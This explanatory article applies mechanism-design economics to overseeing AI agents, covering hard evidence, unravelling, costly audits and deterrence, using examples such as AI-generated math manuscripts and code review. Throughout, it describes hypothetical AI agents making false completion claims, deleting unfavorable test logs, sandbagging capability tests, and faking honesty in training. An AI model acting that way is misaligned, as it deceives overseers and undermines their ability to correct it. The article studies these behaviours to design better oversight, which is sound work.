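# Checking AI claims on a limited budget: mechanism design with hard evidence and costly verification

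## What problem does an overseer with few checks face?

Mechanism design is the part of economics that studies how to write rules for people who know more than the rule-maker and have interests of their own. One branch deals with claims, such as a borrower telling a bank what the business earned, a taxpayer declaring an income, or a job applicant listing qualifications. Sometimes the claimant has proof that a liar could not produce, such as a diploma that the university will confirm. Economists call this *hard evidence*, which its holder can withhold but nobody can forge. In other cases the listener can learn the truth only by paying for an inspection, which economists call *costly verification* or an audit. Economists have studied these problems since the 1970s, and since 2025 several research groups have applied the results to artificial intelligence, where a system may report on its own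 work far more often than anyone can check it.

### The OpenAI manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). They were cheap to make. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (*On mass-produced math*, 2026) very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000.

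Around 45% of the manuscripts came with some code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof step by step, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by mathematicians who use the language. A month earlier, Leech and colleagues counted 42% with a complete certificate. The other manuscripts, roughly 400, need a human referee. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one and, with it, a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

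The release contains claims that a reader can believe at very different prices. One manuscript shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The argument fills 199 pages, but the formal statement takes nine lines and a computer has checked the proof, so a reader who wants to know whether the theorem is true can skip the 199 pages. This claim is *proved*, provided that the formal statement matches the one in the paper. (For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, Xena notes, the code does not state the paper's main theorem at all, and OpenAI never said that it did.)

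A manuscript without code is *checkable at a cost* because someone has to go through the argument, and the work can grow along the way. For example, the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers (whether an algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions) is 62 pages long and depends on two other new results from the same release. Nobody had confirmed those two results when Leech and colleagues wrote.

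The reader cannot check some claims at all. OpenAI stated that it had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. That number matters a lot for judging how reliable the model is, but OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results, and refereeing cannot recover the failures. Someone with access to the company's logs could check the number, so which claims can be checked depends on who is checking. Even full access to the logs would not be enough to check some other claims, such as an AI's statement that it would have reported a problem had it found one, because there is no event to inspect.

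### How scarce is review?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) measures the same shortage in programming. It tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review before they enter the product) at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output with AI within twelve months. By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI authorship. The volume of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the pool of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

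The company closed the gap mostly by handing review to software. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The remaining human review also became thinner. Reviewers wrote comments on about 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%. The median reviewer still produced around three reviews with comments a month, but roughly doubled the number of approvals without comments.

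These data come from one unusually AI-friendly company. He and colleagues also found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reverted. That is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but reverts miss slower damage such as code that nobody can maintain. The three commented reviews a month matter most for an overseer, because they show that careful attention per reviewer hardly changed while the number of things to look at tripled. He and colleagues leave open how an organisation should allocate that attention across AI output.

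An overseer can save effort by judging work on its polish only if bad work is hard to polish. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that this no longer holds for academic papers. Reviewers used to take a long, polished manuscript as a sign of months of work, but with generative AI one author can now produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a whole review cycle. Kostakos offers no measurements, but the reasoning applies well beyond academic publishing.

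### One hundred claims and ten checks

Suppose an AI agent writes software for a company and makes 100 claims a day of the form "this task is done and tested". The engineer who receives them has time to check 10, by rerunning the tests and reading the code. Some of the tasks are unfinished or untested, and the agent knows which. Five quantities describe the situation.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
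|---|---|---|
| g | the agent's gain from a false claim that goes undetected | 1 point, the credit for a finished task |
| F | the agent's penalty when a check exposes a false claim; it also goes without g | the engineer chooses it, in the same points |
| p | the probability that the engineer checks a given claim | 10/100 = 0.1, if the engineer draws at random |
| c | the cost of one check | half an hour of the engineer's time |
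| H | the harm from one undetected false claim | five hours of repairs later on |

Suppose for now that a check always reveals the truth and that 20 of the day's 100 claims are false. Ten random checks will catch two of them on average. The checks take 10 × 0.5 = 5 hours and save 2 × 5 = 10 hours of repairs, so they are worth making. But the other 18 false claims get through and cause 90 hours of repairs. A second engineer making ten more checks would reduce that to 80. Checking all 100 claims would take 50 hours a day, more than anyone has.

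Ten checks find few of the errors, but they can do more if they reduce how many false claims the agent makes. An agent that stands to lose F with probability p on every false claim may do better to admit that a task is unfinished. This applies to all 100 claims, including the 90 that the engineer never opens. The theory assumes that agents respond to incentives in this way, and experiments are needed to test whether language models do.

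### The vocabulary

The *overseer* receives claims and decides what to accept, reward or check. Economists call this party the "principal". The *agent* makes the claims and knows more than the overseer. Here, the engineer is the overseer and the AI that wrote the code is the agent.

The agent's *type* is everything it privately knows that matters to the overseer. For a single claim, the type may be as simple as "tested" or "untested". Over a longer period, it may include how capable the agent is, which the overseer would like to know before assigning harder work.

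A *mechanism* is a rule that fixes what the overseer checks and does after each possible set of claims and evidence. An example is "Check ten claims at random, accept the other ninety, and deduct F points for every false claim found." The *audit rule* is the part of the mechanism that sets the probability that each claim is checked. This probability can depend on what the agent claimed. For example, the engineer might check every change to the payment system and one in twenty of the rest.

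A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if no agent gains by making a false claim. Accepting all 100 claims unread is not incentive compatible, because an agent with an unfinished task gets g for calling it finished and nothing for admitting it is unfinished.

*Commitment* is the overseer's ability to bind itself in advance to a mechanism, even where it would later prefer to act otherwise. Suppose the engineer's rule works so well that only 2 claims in 100 are false. A random check now saves an average of 0.02 × 5 hours, or six minutes, but still takes thirty. An engineer who decides each evening whether to do the checks will therefore skip them. The engineer has commitment if they have set up the system so that no code ships until the ten checks are complete.

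An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. If the agent always claims success and the engineer never checks, they are not in equilibrium once more than one claim in ten is false. The engineer would do better by checking, because a check then saves more time on average than the half hour it takes (at exactly one in ten, it saves 0.1 × 5 hours, which is half an hour).

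Much of mechanism design relies on the *revelation principle*. Informally, if an overseer can achieve an outcome in an equilibrium of some mechanism, however elaborate, it can also achieve that outcome with a mechanism that just has the agent report its type and makes a truthful report the agent's best choice.

Suppose the engineer requires a progress report with each task, and agents with untested work have learned to write "mostly complete" because that phrase gets them half a point and no further questions. The engineer can drop the report, ask "did you test it?", and treat anyone who answers no the same way. Anyone who answers yes gets the treatment that the report of a fully tested task got under the old rule. An agent with untested work could have written that report and chose not to, so it has nothing to gain by answering yes.

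This principle saves the theorist a great deal of work, because the search for the best mechanism can be limited to truthful ones. The engineer must still reward honesty. In the example, the engineer gives half a point for admitting that work is untested, the same as the evasive phrase used to earn. The principle also assumes that the engineer is committed to giving that half point, because an agent will not admit to untested work if the engineer may then withhold it. When some types hold evidence that others lack, the simple version above can fail, and economists need extra conditions to restore it.

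### From lenders to AI systems

Economists came to the problem through finance. A lender who cannot see a borrower's profits would like repayments to depend on them, but that gives the borrower a reason to report low profits. Sending an accountant to check every report would use up the return on the loan, so the lender has to decide which reports should trigger an inspection. Tax offices face much the same question with returns, and insurers with claims. Work on hard evidence began with sellers who can prove the quality of a product but may choose not to disclose it.

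The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, now asks economists to apply these tools to AI. Its Alignment Project is a fund of over £15 million for research on controlling AI and aligning it with human intentions, according to the forum version of *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, one of the project's research agendas. *Economic Theory and Game Theory* asks what information a strategic AI would choose to reveal, and whether a mechanism could get it to reveal more. It cites Paul Milgrom's 1981 work on verifiable disclosure and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 work on "cheap talk", meaning messages that are free to send and that no one can verify. Cheap talk, which includes any claim the overseer cannot check at all, can still inform, but it does so less as the interests of speaker and listener diverge.

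The agenda also acknowledges that some of the economics may not carry over to AI. For example, Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that when an employer does not know everything a worker is able to do, the contract with the best guarantee for the employer gives the worker a fixed share of the output. The proof assumes that no available action, such as sabotage, could severely harm the employer. Such harmful actions are among those an overseer of an advanced AI most needs to consider, and AISI asks what the best mechanism would be without this assumption.

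### What takes the place of money

Lenders and tax offices deal in money. An AI agent usually has no money to lose, so g and F must be measured in something else, and overseers have several options.

The overseer's most direct tool is *training reward*. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's behaviour and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. A false claim that passes gets the same score as a true one, which is the gain g, while a false claim that a check exposes can get a very low score. Overseers can also use *selection*, in which they collect several proposals, reject any that contains a false claim, and adopt one of the rest. *Permissions* work over a longer period. For example, an agent with a clean record may ship code without approval, but loses that right if a check catches it making a false claim. The last tool is *retraining*, in which the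 developer changes or replaces the model.

These penalties depend on different assumptions about the agent. Losing a permission or a selection is a penalty only for an agent with some aim that it serves. Training reward requires no such aim, because training tends to make false claims rarer if they score worse on average than honest ones. The calculation with g, F and p is the same in both cases, but it describes the agent's choice when a permission or selection is at stake, and how training tends to change the agent when reward is.

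Training can also change what an AI pursues, whereas a fine doesn't change what a taxpayer wants. AISI notes that most of the economic literature has no counterpart to this. An AI that knows it is in training may behave honestly there only to avoid being changed. The agenda suggests treating the possible training environments as the "contracting space", the set of terms that an overseer can write into its deal with the agent.

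The size of F is also less certain than in finance, where a court can enforce a fine that the law sets in advance. An overseer can take from an AI only what it has, and outside training the loss is a penalty only if the AI cares about it. If the agent in the example has no special permissions and expects its developer to retrain it next month whatever it does, threatening to remove permissions or retrain it adds almost nothing to F.

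## What can the overseer learn from proof, and from its absence?

Nobody can forge hard evidence, so the overseer doesn't need to threaten a penalty for false evidence. But the overseer must decide what to infer when an agent presents no evidence.

Suppose each task the coding agent finishes has a quality between 0 and 1, such as the share of the requirements that the code meets. A test server measures the quality and gives the agent a signed log of the result. The agent can delete the log but cannot alter it. The engineer credits each task with the quality they expect given what they have seen, and the agent acts to maximize that credit.

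### Why the agent ends up showing everything

Suppose first that every task produces a log showing its quality, and that all qualities from 0 to 1 are equally likely. If the agent never attached a log, the engineer would credit each task with the average, 0.5. The agent would then gain by attaching the log for any task above 0.5. Expecting this, the engineer would infer that tasks without logs lie between 0 and 0.5, and would credit them with 0.25. The agent would then gain by attaching the logs for tasks between 0.25 and 0.5 as well, which would lower the credit for the rest to 0.125. The credit for a missing log halves each round and is stable only at zero, where the agent attaches the log for every task with quality above zero. Economists call this *unravelling*.

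Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows the exact number. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If a box is labeled "at least six", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that an unlabeled box holds none. Grossman found that even a monopolist whose customers will never come back, the seller with the most reason to mislead, discloses everything.

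The rounds of reasoning are not essential. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, has a short proof that does without them, and it carries over to the engineer as follows:

1. The agent can always prove a task's exact quality, so it will send a different report only if that report earns at least as much credit. Credit is therefore never below the true quality.
2. The engineer's credit for a report is the average quality of the tasks that come with that report. Over all tasks, then, credit and quality have the same average.
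3. If one quantity is never below another and the two have the same average, they must be equal (except perhaps in cases with probability zero). So each task gets credit for exactly its true quality.

The proof assumes that attaching a log is free, that the agent always wants a higher estimate, and that the engineer reads the logs. Milgrom describes an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores whatever the salesman reports, so the salesman reports nothing useful. Milgrom considers this unnatural and rules it out by requiring the buyer to act on any report that arrives. But an overseer with too little time to read reports might well end up in this equilibrium.

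The strongest assumption is that the engineer knows there is a log to show. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom suggests studying what happens when the buyer cannot, but leaves that problem to others.

### When some good work has no proof

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) wanted to explain why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the firm's earnings. In the model, which economists now call Dye evidence, an agent has exact proof of its type with some probability and otherwise has no proof. An agent without proof cannot show that it has none.

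In the example, suppose the test server sometimes crashes for reasons unrelated to the code's quality, so a task produces a log with probability q. When a log is missing, the engineer cannot tell whether it was lost in a crash or deleted.

With q = 0.5, unravelling starts as before. The credit for a missing log begins at 0.5, and the agent attaches every log that shows quality above 0.5. But missing logs now come from two groups. Half of all tasks never had a log, and their average quality is 0.5. Another quarter had a log that the agent deleted, and their average quality is 0.25. The average across both groups is about 0.417. One more round lowers it to 0.414, and the tasks that never had a log keep it from falling further.

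To find the resting point for any q, call it x. The agent deletes logs below x and attaches logs above it, and x must equal the average quality of the tasks without a log attached. Those tasks come from two groups:

- A share 1 − q of all tasks never had a log. Their average quality is 1/2.
- A share q·x of all tasks had a log below x. Their average quality is x/2.

This gives

x = [(1 − q)·(1/2) + q·x·(x/2)] / [(1 − q) + q·x]

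which simplifies to q·x² + 2(1 − q)·x − (1 − q) = 0. If s stands for the square root of 1 − q, the solution is x = s/(1 + s). Conveniently, s is also the share of tasks that arrive without a log.

| Probability that a log exists (q) | Credit for a missing log (x) | Tasks that arrive without a log | Share of those where the agent deleted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
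| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | – |

In the row for q = 0.99, the server loses one log in a hundred, but ten tasks in a hundred arrive without a log because the agent has deleted the other nine. The agent can pass off these deletions as accidental losses, even though real losses are much rarer.

The engineer's estimates are still right on average, but they are wrong about individual tasks. With q = 0.9, excellent code whose log the server lost gets an estimate of 0.24, and so does code of quality 0.05 whose log the agent deleted. The engineer could fix much of this by having the server send a one-line notice, without the result, whenever it produces a log. The engineer would then know which logs exist, so unravelling would work in full for those tasks, and tasks with no log would get their fair average of 0.5.

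How much a missing proof should count against a claim thus depends on how often good work comes with one. A reader who assumed that every OpenAI manuscript without Lean code was wrong would be treating good work as if it always came with a proof (q = 1), but a correct argument may lack code because nobody has formalised it.

### Evidence as a set of types

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, define a piece of evidence as a set of types, namely those that could present it. A house deed, for example, proves that its holder is one of the types who own a house. Each type t has a collection E(t) of sets that it can prove, and two conditions make these sets behave like evidence:

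- **Proof is true.** If t can prove a set, then t belongs to that set.
- **Proof is consistent.** If t can prove a set and another type s belongs to it, then s can prove it too. Otherwise the evidence would have ruled s out.

The earlier examples fit this definition. Unravelling requires that each type can prove the set containing only itself, or at least a set in which it is the worst member, such as "at least six apples" for an agent with six. With Dye evidence, the type includes whether a log exists. An agent with a log can prove its exact type, while an agent without one can prove only the set of all types, which gives the overseer no information.

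Much of the theory also assumes *normality*, which means that an agent can present all its evidence together. Suppose the engineer runs a security test and a speed test. Agent X can pass only the security test, agent Z only the speed test, and agent Y both. A security log proves that the agent is in {X, Y}, and a speed log proves that it is in {Y, Z}. If Y can attach both logs, they prove that it is Y, the only agent in both sets. If the submission form accepts only one log, Y cannot prove that it is Y, and normality fails.

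Kartik and Tercieux (2008), in *Implementation with Evidence*, interpret normality as the absence of time constraints on presenting evidence, which makes it a doubtful assumption for an overseer whose time is scarce. Milgrom analyses a salesman with many pieces of data and a buyer who can take in only a few. In equilibrium the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If an agent with twenty test scores may show only three, and shows 95, 92 and 90, the engineer can correctly conclude that the other seventeen are at most 90, but still knows far less than if they had read all twenty.

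### When the right outcome requires a lie

The revelation principle allows an overseer to consider only mechanisms in which agents report truthfully. Under *partial verifiability*, each type can pass for some other types but not for all of them. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, found that the principle then holds only under a condition on which types can pass for which others.

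Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, restates their counterexample, which can be recast in terms of skill certificates. Agents have one of three skill levels. The test is lenient, so a level 1 agent can get a certificate for level 1 or 2, and a level 2 agent for level 2 or 3. A level 3 agent can get one only for level 3. All agents want access to the company's live servers, but the engineer wants to give it only to levels 2 and 3.

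The engineer can achieve this by giving access to anyone with a level 3 certificate. Level 1 agents can't get one but level 2 agents can, so the right agents get access, though the level 2 agents do so by overstating their level. If the engineer also accepts level 2 certificates so that level 2 agents can be honest, level 1 agents can obtain those certificates and get access too. No rule of this kind gives the engineer both the right outcome and honest certificates.

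The problem arises because level 1 can pass for level 2, and level 2 can pass for level 3, but level 1 cannot pass for level 3. Green and Laffont's *nested range condition* excludes such cases by requiring that if one type can pass for a second, and the second for a third, then the first can pass for the third. Under this condition, an agent that can copy another type's honest report could already have copied whatever that type sent under the old rule, so switching to honest reports creates no new way to cheat. Strausz thinks the condition arises naturally in many practical settings, whereas Singh and Wittman (2001) suggest that it may be too restrictive.

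Strausz also shows that the overseer can restore the principle by separating what the agent says from what it has to present. A level 2 agent truthfully says "level 2", and the rule then requires it to hand in a level 3 certificate. A level 1 agent gains nothing by saying "level 2", because it cannot produce that certificate. An overseer that cannot dictate which evidence an agent presents can often reach the same outcomes if it can respond to unwanted evidence in a way that every type dislikes, such as by rejecting the work.

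In *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, Bull and Watson (2002) start from the documents that agents hold and ask when it makes sense to speak of an agent "declaring its type". They answer that it does under normality, which means that an agent who can present another type's complete file holds everything that type holds. The agent can therefore present any file that the other type can. Under normality, the only one-round mechanisms the overseer needs to consider are those that ask every agent to state its type and present its complete file.

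Without normality, agents can still state their types truthfully, but the meaning of a document depends on the rule. On the form that accepts one log, Y should attach its security log if the engineer wants to reward agents that pass the security test, and its speed log if the engineer wants to reward speed. No single-round rule can reward Y alone, because whichever log Y attaches, either X or Z can attach the same one and claim to be Y.

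More rounds can help. Bull and Watson show that without normality the overseer can limit itself to three-stage mechanisms, in which agents make claims, the overseer replies, and the agents then present evidence. In the example, when an agent claims to pass both tests, the engineer could toss a coin to decide which log to request. Y can always comply. Half the time, X lacks the requested log, so its expected gain from the lie is g/2 − F/2, which is negative if the penalty F is larger than the gain g. The engineer can then separate Y from the others by reading only one log per claim.

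### Capability is easier to hide than to fake

Some evidence can understate the truth but not overstate it. Kartik and Tercieux give the example of workers who certify their output by bringing it to the employer, and who can bring less than they produced but never more. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the same idea to AI capabilities. A capable AI can fail a test on purpose, which AI researchers call *sandbagging*, but an AI that lacks a capability cannot pass a test that requires it.

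Unravelling works well when an AI wants to look capable, since it will then show what it can do. It does not help when an AI wants to look weak, perhaps because a high score would bring tighter restrictions. An AI that cannot do a task has no way to prove it, because a more capable AI could produce exactly the same failures. If the overseer treats every failed test as suspicious, it will therefore also suspect AIs that cannot do the task.

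Bergemann and colleagues describe an AI's type by what it can do, what it wants, what it believes, and what it can find out before acting. They define a *verification order*, in which one type ranks at or above another if it can pass every evaluation that the other can. A type can claim to be any type at or below itself. The order is transitive, so if one type can claim to be a second, and the second can claim to be a third, the first can also claim to be the third. This property can fail in Green and Laffont's setting.

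This gives a revelation principle with one addition. After the AI reports truthfully, the overseer recommends a course of action and sets rewards, and the AI follows the recommendation. The mechanism must recommend only actions that the reported type can carry out. It must also make honesty and obedience together the AI's best choice, because a mechanism that deters misreporting and disobedience separately may fail to deter the combination. For example, an AI might underperform on a test to get a certain permission and then use the permission for something else.

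A "report" here can be any behaviour the overseer considers before deployment, including test scores and a record from a trial period. The AI can also deceive without planning to. Bergemann and colleagues point out that if developers retrain or remove models whenever they detect misconduct, the remaining models may be those that misbehave only where oversight is weak.

Their sandbagging model shows the value of one-sided evidence. An AI chooses an action, such as how much of a budget to spend. The right amount, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The AI observes θ but wants to spend θ + b, where b is its bias. The overseer doesn't observe θ but wants the AI to spend exactly that amount, and its loss is the square of the difference between θ and what the AI spends. The AI's capability, k, is the most it can spend. The overseer commits to a rule that caps spending based on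 the AI's test score.

If the overseer knew the AI's capability and bias, the best cap would be 1 − b, or k if k is lower. A cap matters only when the AI would otherwise exceed it, which happens when θ is above cap − b. In those cases θ averages halfway between cap − b and 1, and the overseer does best when the cap equals that average. Solving cap = (cap − b + 1)/2 gives cap = 1 − b, which is 0.75 for a bias of 0.25.

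But the overseer does not know k, and an AI can imitate any type with a lower k. So the cap must never fall as the score rises, or a more capable AI would choose a lower score to get a looser cap. Whether this constraint hurts the overseer depends on how bias changes with capability. The table uses two of the example bias patterns from Bergemann and colleagues, b = 0.5 − 0.4k and b = 0.4k − 0.1.

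| Capability (k) | Bias, if it falls with capability | Best cap | Bias, if it rises with capability | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

When more capable models are less biased, the best cap rises with capability. No AI gains by sandbagging, and more biased AIs cannot pass the tests that would earn them more freedom. The overseer does as well as if it could observe capability and bias directly.

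When more capable models are more biased, the best cap for the most capable AI (0.70) can be lower than the best cap for the one below it (0.78). The most capable AI would therefore score like the weaker one to get the higher cap. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the overseer can then do no better than a single cap for every AI. If capability is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, that cap is about 0.75. The overseer could have chosen it without running any test, so the evaluation doesn't help set the cap.

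They also consider a mixed case in which models of middling capability are the most biased. The overseer sets one cap for a middle range of capability but can relax it for the most capable models, which can prove they are past the dangerous range.

The result is bad news for policies that tie restrictions to measured capability, if more capable models also have more reason to hide what they can do. But Bergemann and colleagues stress that it rests on a good deal of simplification. Their formal model assumes that the overseer knows exactly how an AI's bias varies with its capability, which no developer knows today. It also assumes that the AI can hide any capability perfectly. Techniques that expose hidden abilities, such as adding a little noise to the AI, would reduce the number of types it can imitate and make tests more useful. Finally, the formal model assumes that an AI can't fake a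 capability, but one that saw the answers during training may pass a test without having the skill the test is supposed to measure.

### What a machine-checked proof certifies

A computer-checked proof is close to ideal hard evidence. Anyone can rerun the check, and an agent cannot get a proof of a false statement to pass unless the checking software has a bug or the proof relies on a false assumption. But the check certifies only the formal statement, not whether that statement expresses what the reader had in mind.

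Suppose the engineer asks for a program that sorts lists, with a proof that it works. The agent proves that the program's output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this statement, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

Mathematical statements can go wrong in less obvious ways. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 for natural numbers, and the standard library defines division by zero as zero. These conventions are convenient for programmers, but a formula that relies on them may mean something different from the same formula in a textbook. A theorem can also have assumptions that contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the proof checker will correctly accept a proof of the theorem even though there is no case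 to which it applies.

The reader of a formal proof can therefore skip the argument but must still read the statement and every definition it uses. This is quick when the definitions come from a library that many mathematicians have already read, and slower when the agent has written its own. The step matters because the code can prove something other than the paper's main result, as it does for some theorems in the OpenAI release.

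It also matters who writes the statement. If the engineer writes it before the agent starts, the agent cannot pick an easier one, although it can still exploit a mistake in it, like the one about sorting. If the agent writes both the statement and the proof, its claim that the statement matches the engineer's request is unproved, and the engineer has to check it like any other claim.

Some claims are too vague to formalise. Grossman's example is a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can verify because it is unclear what "best" means. Grossman considers warranties for goods whose quality is too costly to describe or verify. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but can easily see whether it breaks down. If the seller could offer a full warranty against breakdowns but offers less, buyers who dislike risk should infer that the seller is hiding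 poor quality. An engineer could make the agent's credit depend on whether its code fails within a month, as long as the agent still has something to lose by then.

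## How often must an unproved claim be checked for honesty to pay?

When a claim comes without proof, the engineer has to check it or take it on trust. If checks always reveal the truth, an agent that falsely claims success gains g when the engineer doesn't check and loses F when they do. With a check probability of p, the lie earns on average

(1 − p)·g − p·F

Admitting the problem earns nothing, so the agent has no reason to lie if this is zero or less, which rearranges to

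p ≥ g/(g + F)

This is the *deterrence condition*. In the running example g = 1 and p = 0.1, so the lie earns an expected 0.9 − 0.1·F, and the penalty must be at least nine times the gain to deter lying. The engineer would have to check half of all claims if the penalty were 1 point, but only one in a hundred if it were 99.

The condition does not include the cost of a check or the harm from a lie, but both matter when the engineer decides whether deterring lies is worth the cost of checking. The probability in the condition is the agent's own estimate of how likely a claim is to be checked, so an agent that can guess which ten claims the engineer will check can safely lie in the other ninety.

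The engineer can use a smaller penalty by giving points for admissions. If admitting that a task is untested earns half a point, a lie must earn no more than half a point on average, and a penalty of 4 is enough. But the agent then has less reason to test, since a tested task earns only half a point more than an untested one.

The trade-off between p and F goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime. Raskolnikov and Dari-Mattiacci (2021) explain that in Becker's theory, only the product of the detection probability and the sanction matters to someone who responds to expected penalties. They consider this incomplete because an audit can also benefit an honest person. For example, if the authorities examine and accept a property developer's tax treatment, the developer no longer has to worry about it in later years.

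### Checking the claims a liar would make

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) tried to explain why so many loans promise a fixed repayment, when payments that varied with the borrower's profits would share the risk better. In the model, the borrower reports a profit, which the lender can check only through a costly inspection. The two sides agree in advance which reports trigger an inspection and what the borrower pays in each case. Any given report is either always inspected or never inspected.

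The borrower must pay the same fixed sum for every reported profit that isn't inspected, because otherwise they would report whichever one carried the lowest payment. The borrower must also have a reason to request an inspection when the contract calls for one, so the payment after an inspection, plus the cost of the inspection, must be less than the fixed sum. Townsend proves, under some further assumptions, that the inspected profits are the lowest ones. A borrower who does well therefore pays the fixed sum without an audit, while one who does badly defaults and is audited. Insurance with a deductible works the same way, since people bear small losses themselves and the insurer verifies large ones.

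Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, derive the standard debt contract from a simple model of lending. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and if it cannot pay, the lender verifies the borrower's income and takes all of it.

To see why this saves on checks, suppose a borrower's income is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, a check costs 5, and the lender needs 30 on average after paying for checks. All three contracts below give the lender that average.

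| Contract | Reports the lender checks | Average spending on checks |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower owes 40; below that, the lender takes everything | below 40 | 2 |
| Borrower owes 60; below that, the lender takes half | below 60 | 3 |
| Lender takes 70% of any income | all | 5 |

Taking everything from a borrower in default keeps the fixed sum low, so the lender has to check less often.

Checks should go to the claims a liar would want to make. A borrower gains by reporting a low income, so the lender checks low reports. A coding agent gains by saying that its work is done, so the engineer doesn't need to check an admission that it isn't. If the agent admits to the 20 untested tasks among the day's 100, the ten checks have to cover only 80 claims of success. The probability of checking each claim rises to 12.5%, and a penalty of 7 is enough. An AI that wants to hide its capabilities gains by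 reporting that it failed a test, so the checks should go to reported failures.

### Why random checks are cheaper

Checking every claim often deters lying more than necessary. For example, a borrower has an income of either 20 or 100, and owes the lender 20 if poor and 60 if rich. A lender who checks every report of 20 will catch any rich borrower who lies. But a rich borrower gains only 40 from an undetected lie, and if the lender detects it and takes everything, the borrower loses the 40 it could have kept by being honest. With g and F both at 40, the deterrence condition gives a probability of one half, so the lender needs to check only half of these reports, chosen at random. Townsend proves that random checks can do better in a similar example with two incomes, and concedes that this is a major criticism of the scheme in which checks are certain.

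Randomising doesn't help with the debt contract in the first row of the table. A borrower with an income of 40 hands over all of it, so it has nothing more to lose if the lender catches it in a lie. With F = 0, the condition requires p = 1. *Tight Samurai Accountant* (Kattwinkel and Preusser, 2025) shows that, in its model, an efficient rule avoids random checks only when the payments take the form of debt. An overseer who wants to check less often by randomising has to leave honest agents with something to lose.

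Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, work out what efficient random checks look like. In their model, a tax collector cannot see people's wealth. For each level of wealth a person might report, the collector sets a payment, a probability of checking, and a payment that replaces the original one after a check. Nobody can pay more than they own, and the collector never pays anyone a net reward. A scheme is efficient if no other scheme raises as much money with less checking.

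In every efficient scheme, the probability of a check falls as reported wealth rises, and the collector never checks the highest report. A person whose report a check confirms pays no more than they would have without the check, and often gets money back. These results do not depend on how many people are rich or poor.

In their example, half the people have wealth 1, a quarter have 2 and a quarter have 3. A check costs 1. The following scheme raises the most money after the cost of checks.

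| Reported wealth | Payment without a check | Probability of a check | Payment if a check confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3/5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0 | – |

A person with 3 keeps 0.8 by being honest. If they claim to have 2, they keep 1 when no check follows, which happens four times in five, so they average 0.8. If they claim to have 1, they keep 2 when no check follows, but that happens only two times in five, so they again average 0.8. The collector ends up with 1.1 per person on average, compared with at most 1 if it had to check each claim either always or never.

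### Paying for confirmed honesty

The refund in the second row of that table makes lying less attractive. A person with wealth 2 pays 1.6 on average. If the collector charged 1.6 with no refund, someone with 3 could claim to have 2 and keep 1.4 whenever no check followed. The collector would then need to check that report 43% of the time instead of 20%. Demanding 2 and returning it when a check confirms the report costs an honest person the same on average, but a liar never gets the refund.

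Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, study a government that wants to redistribute income but can observe it only at a cost. They show that in very general circumstances the government should check some reports at random and reward the taxpayers it finds to be truthful. Border and Sobel's proof that the probability of a check falls as wealth rises is less general, because it assumes that people care only about their average payoff. They did not know whether the result extends to people who dislike risk.

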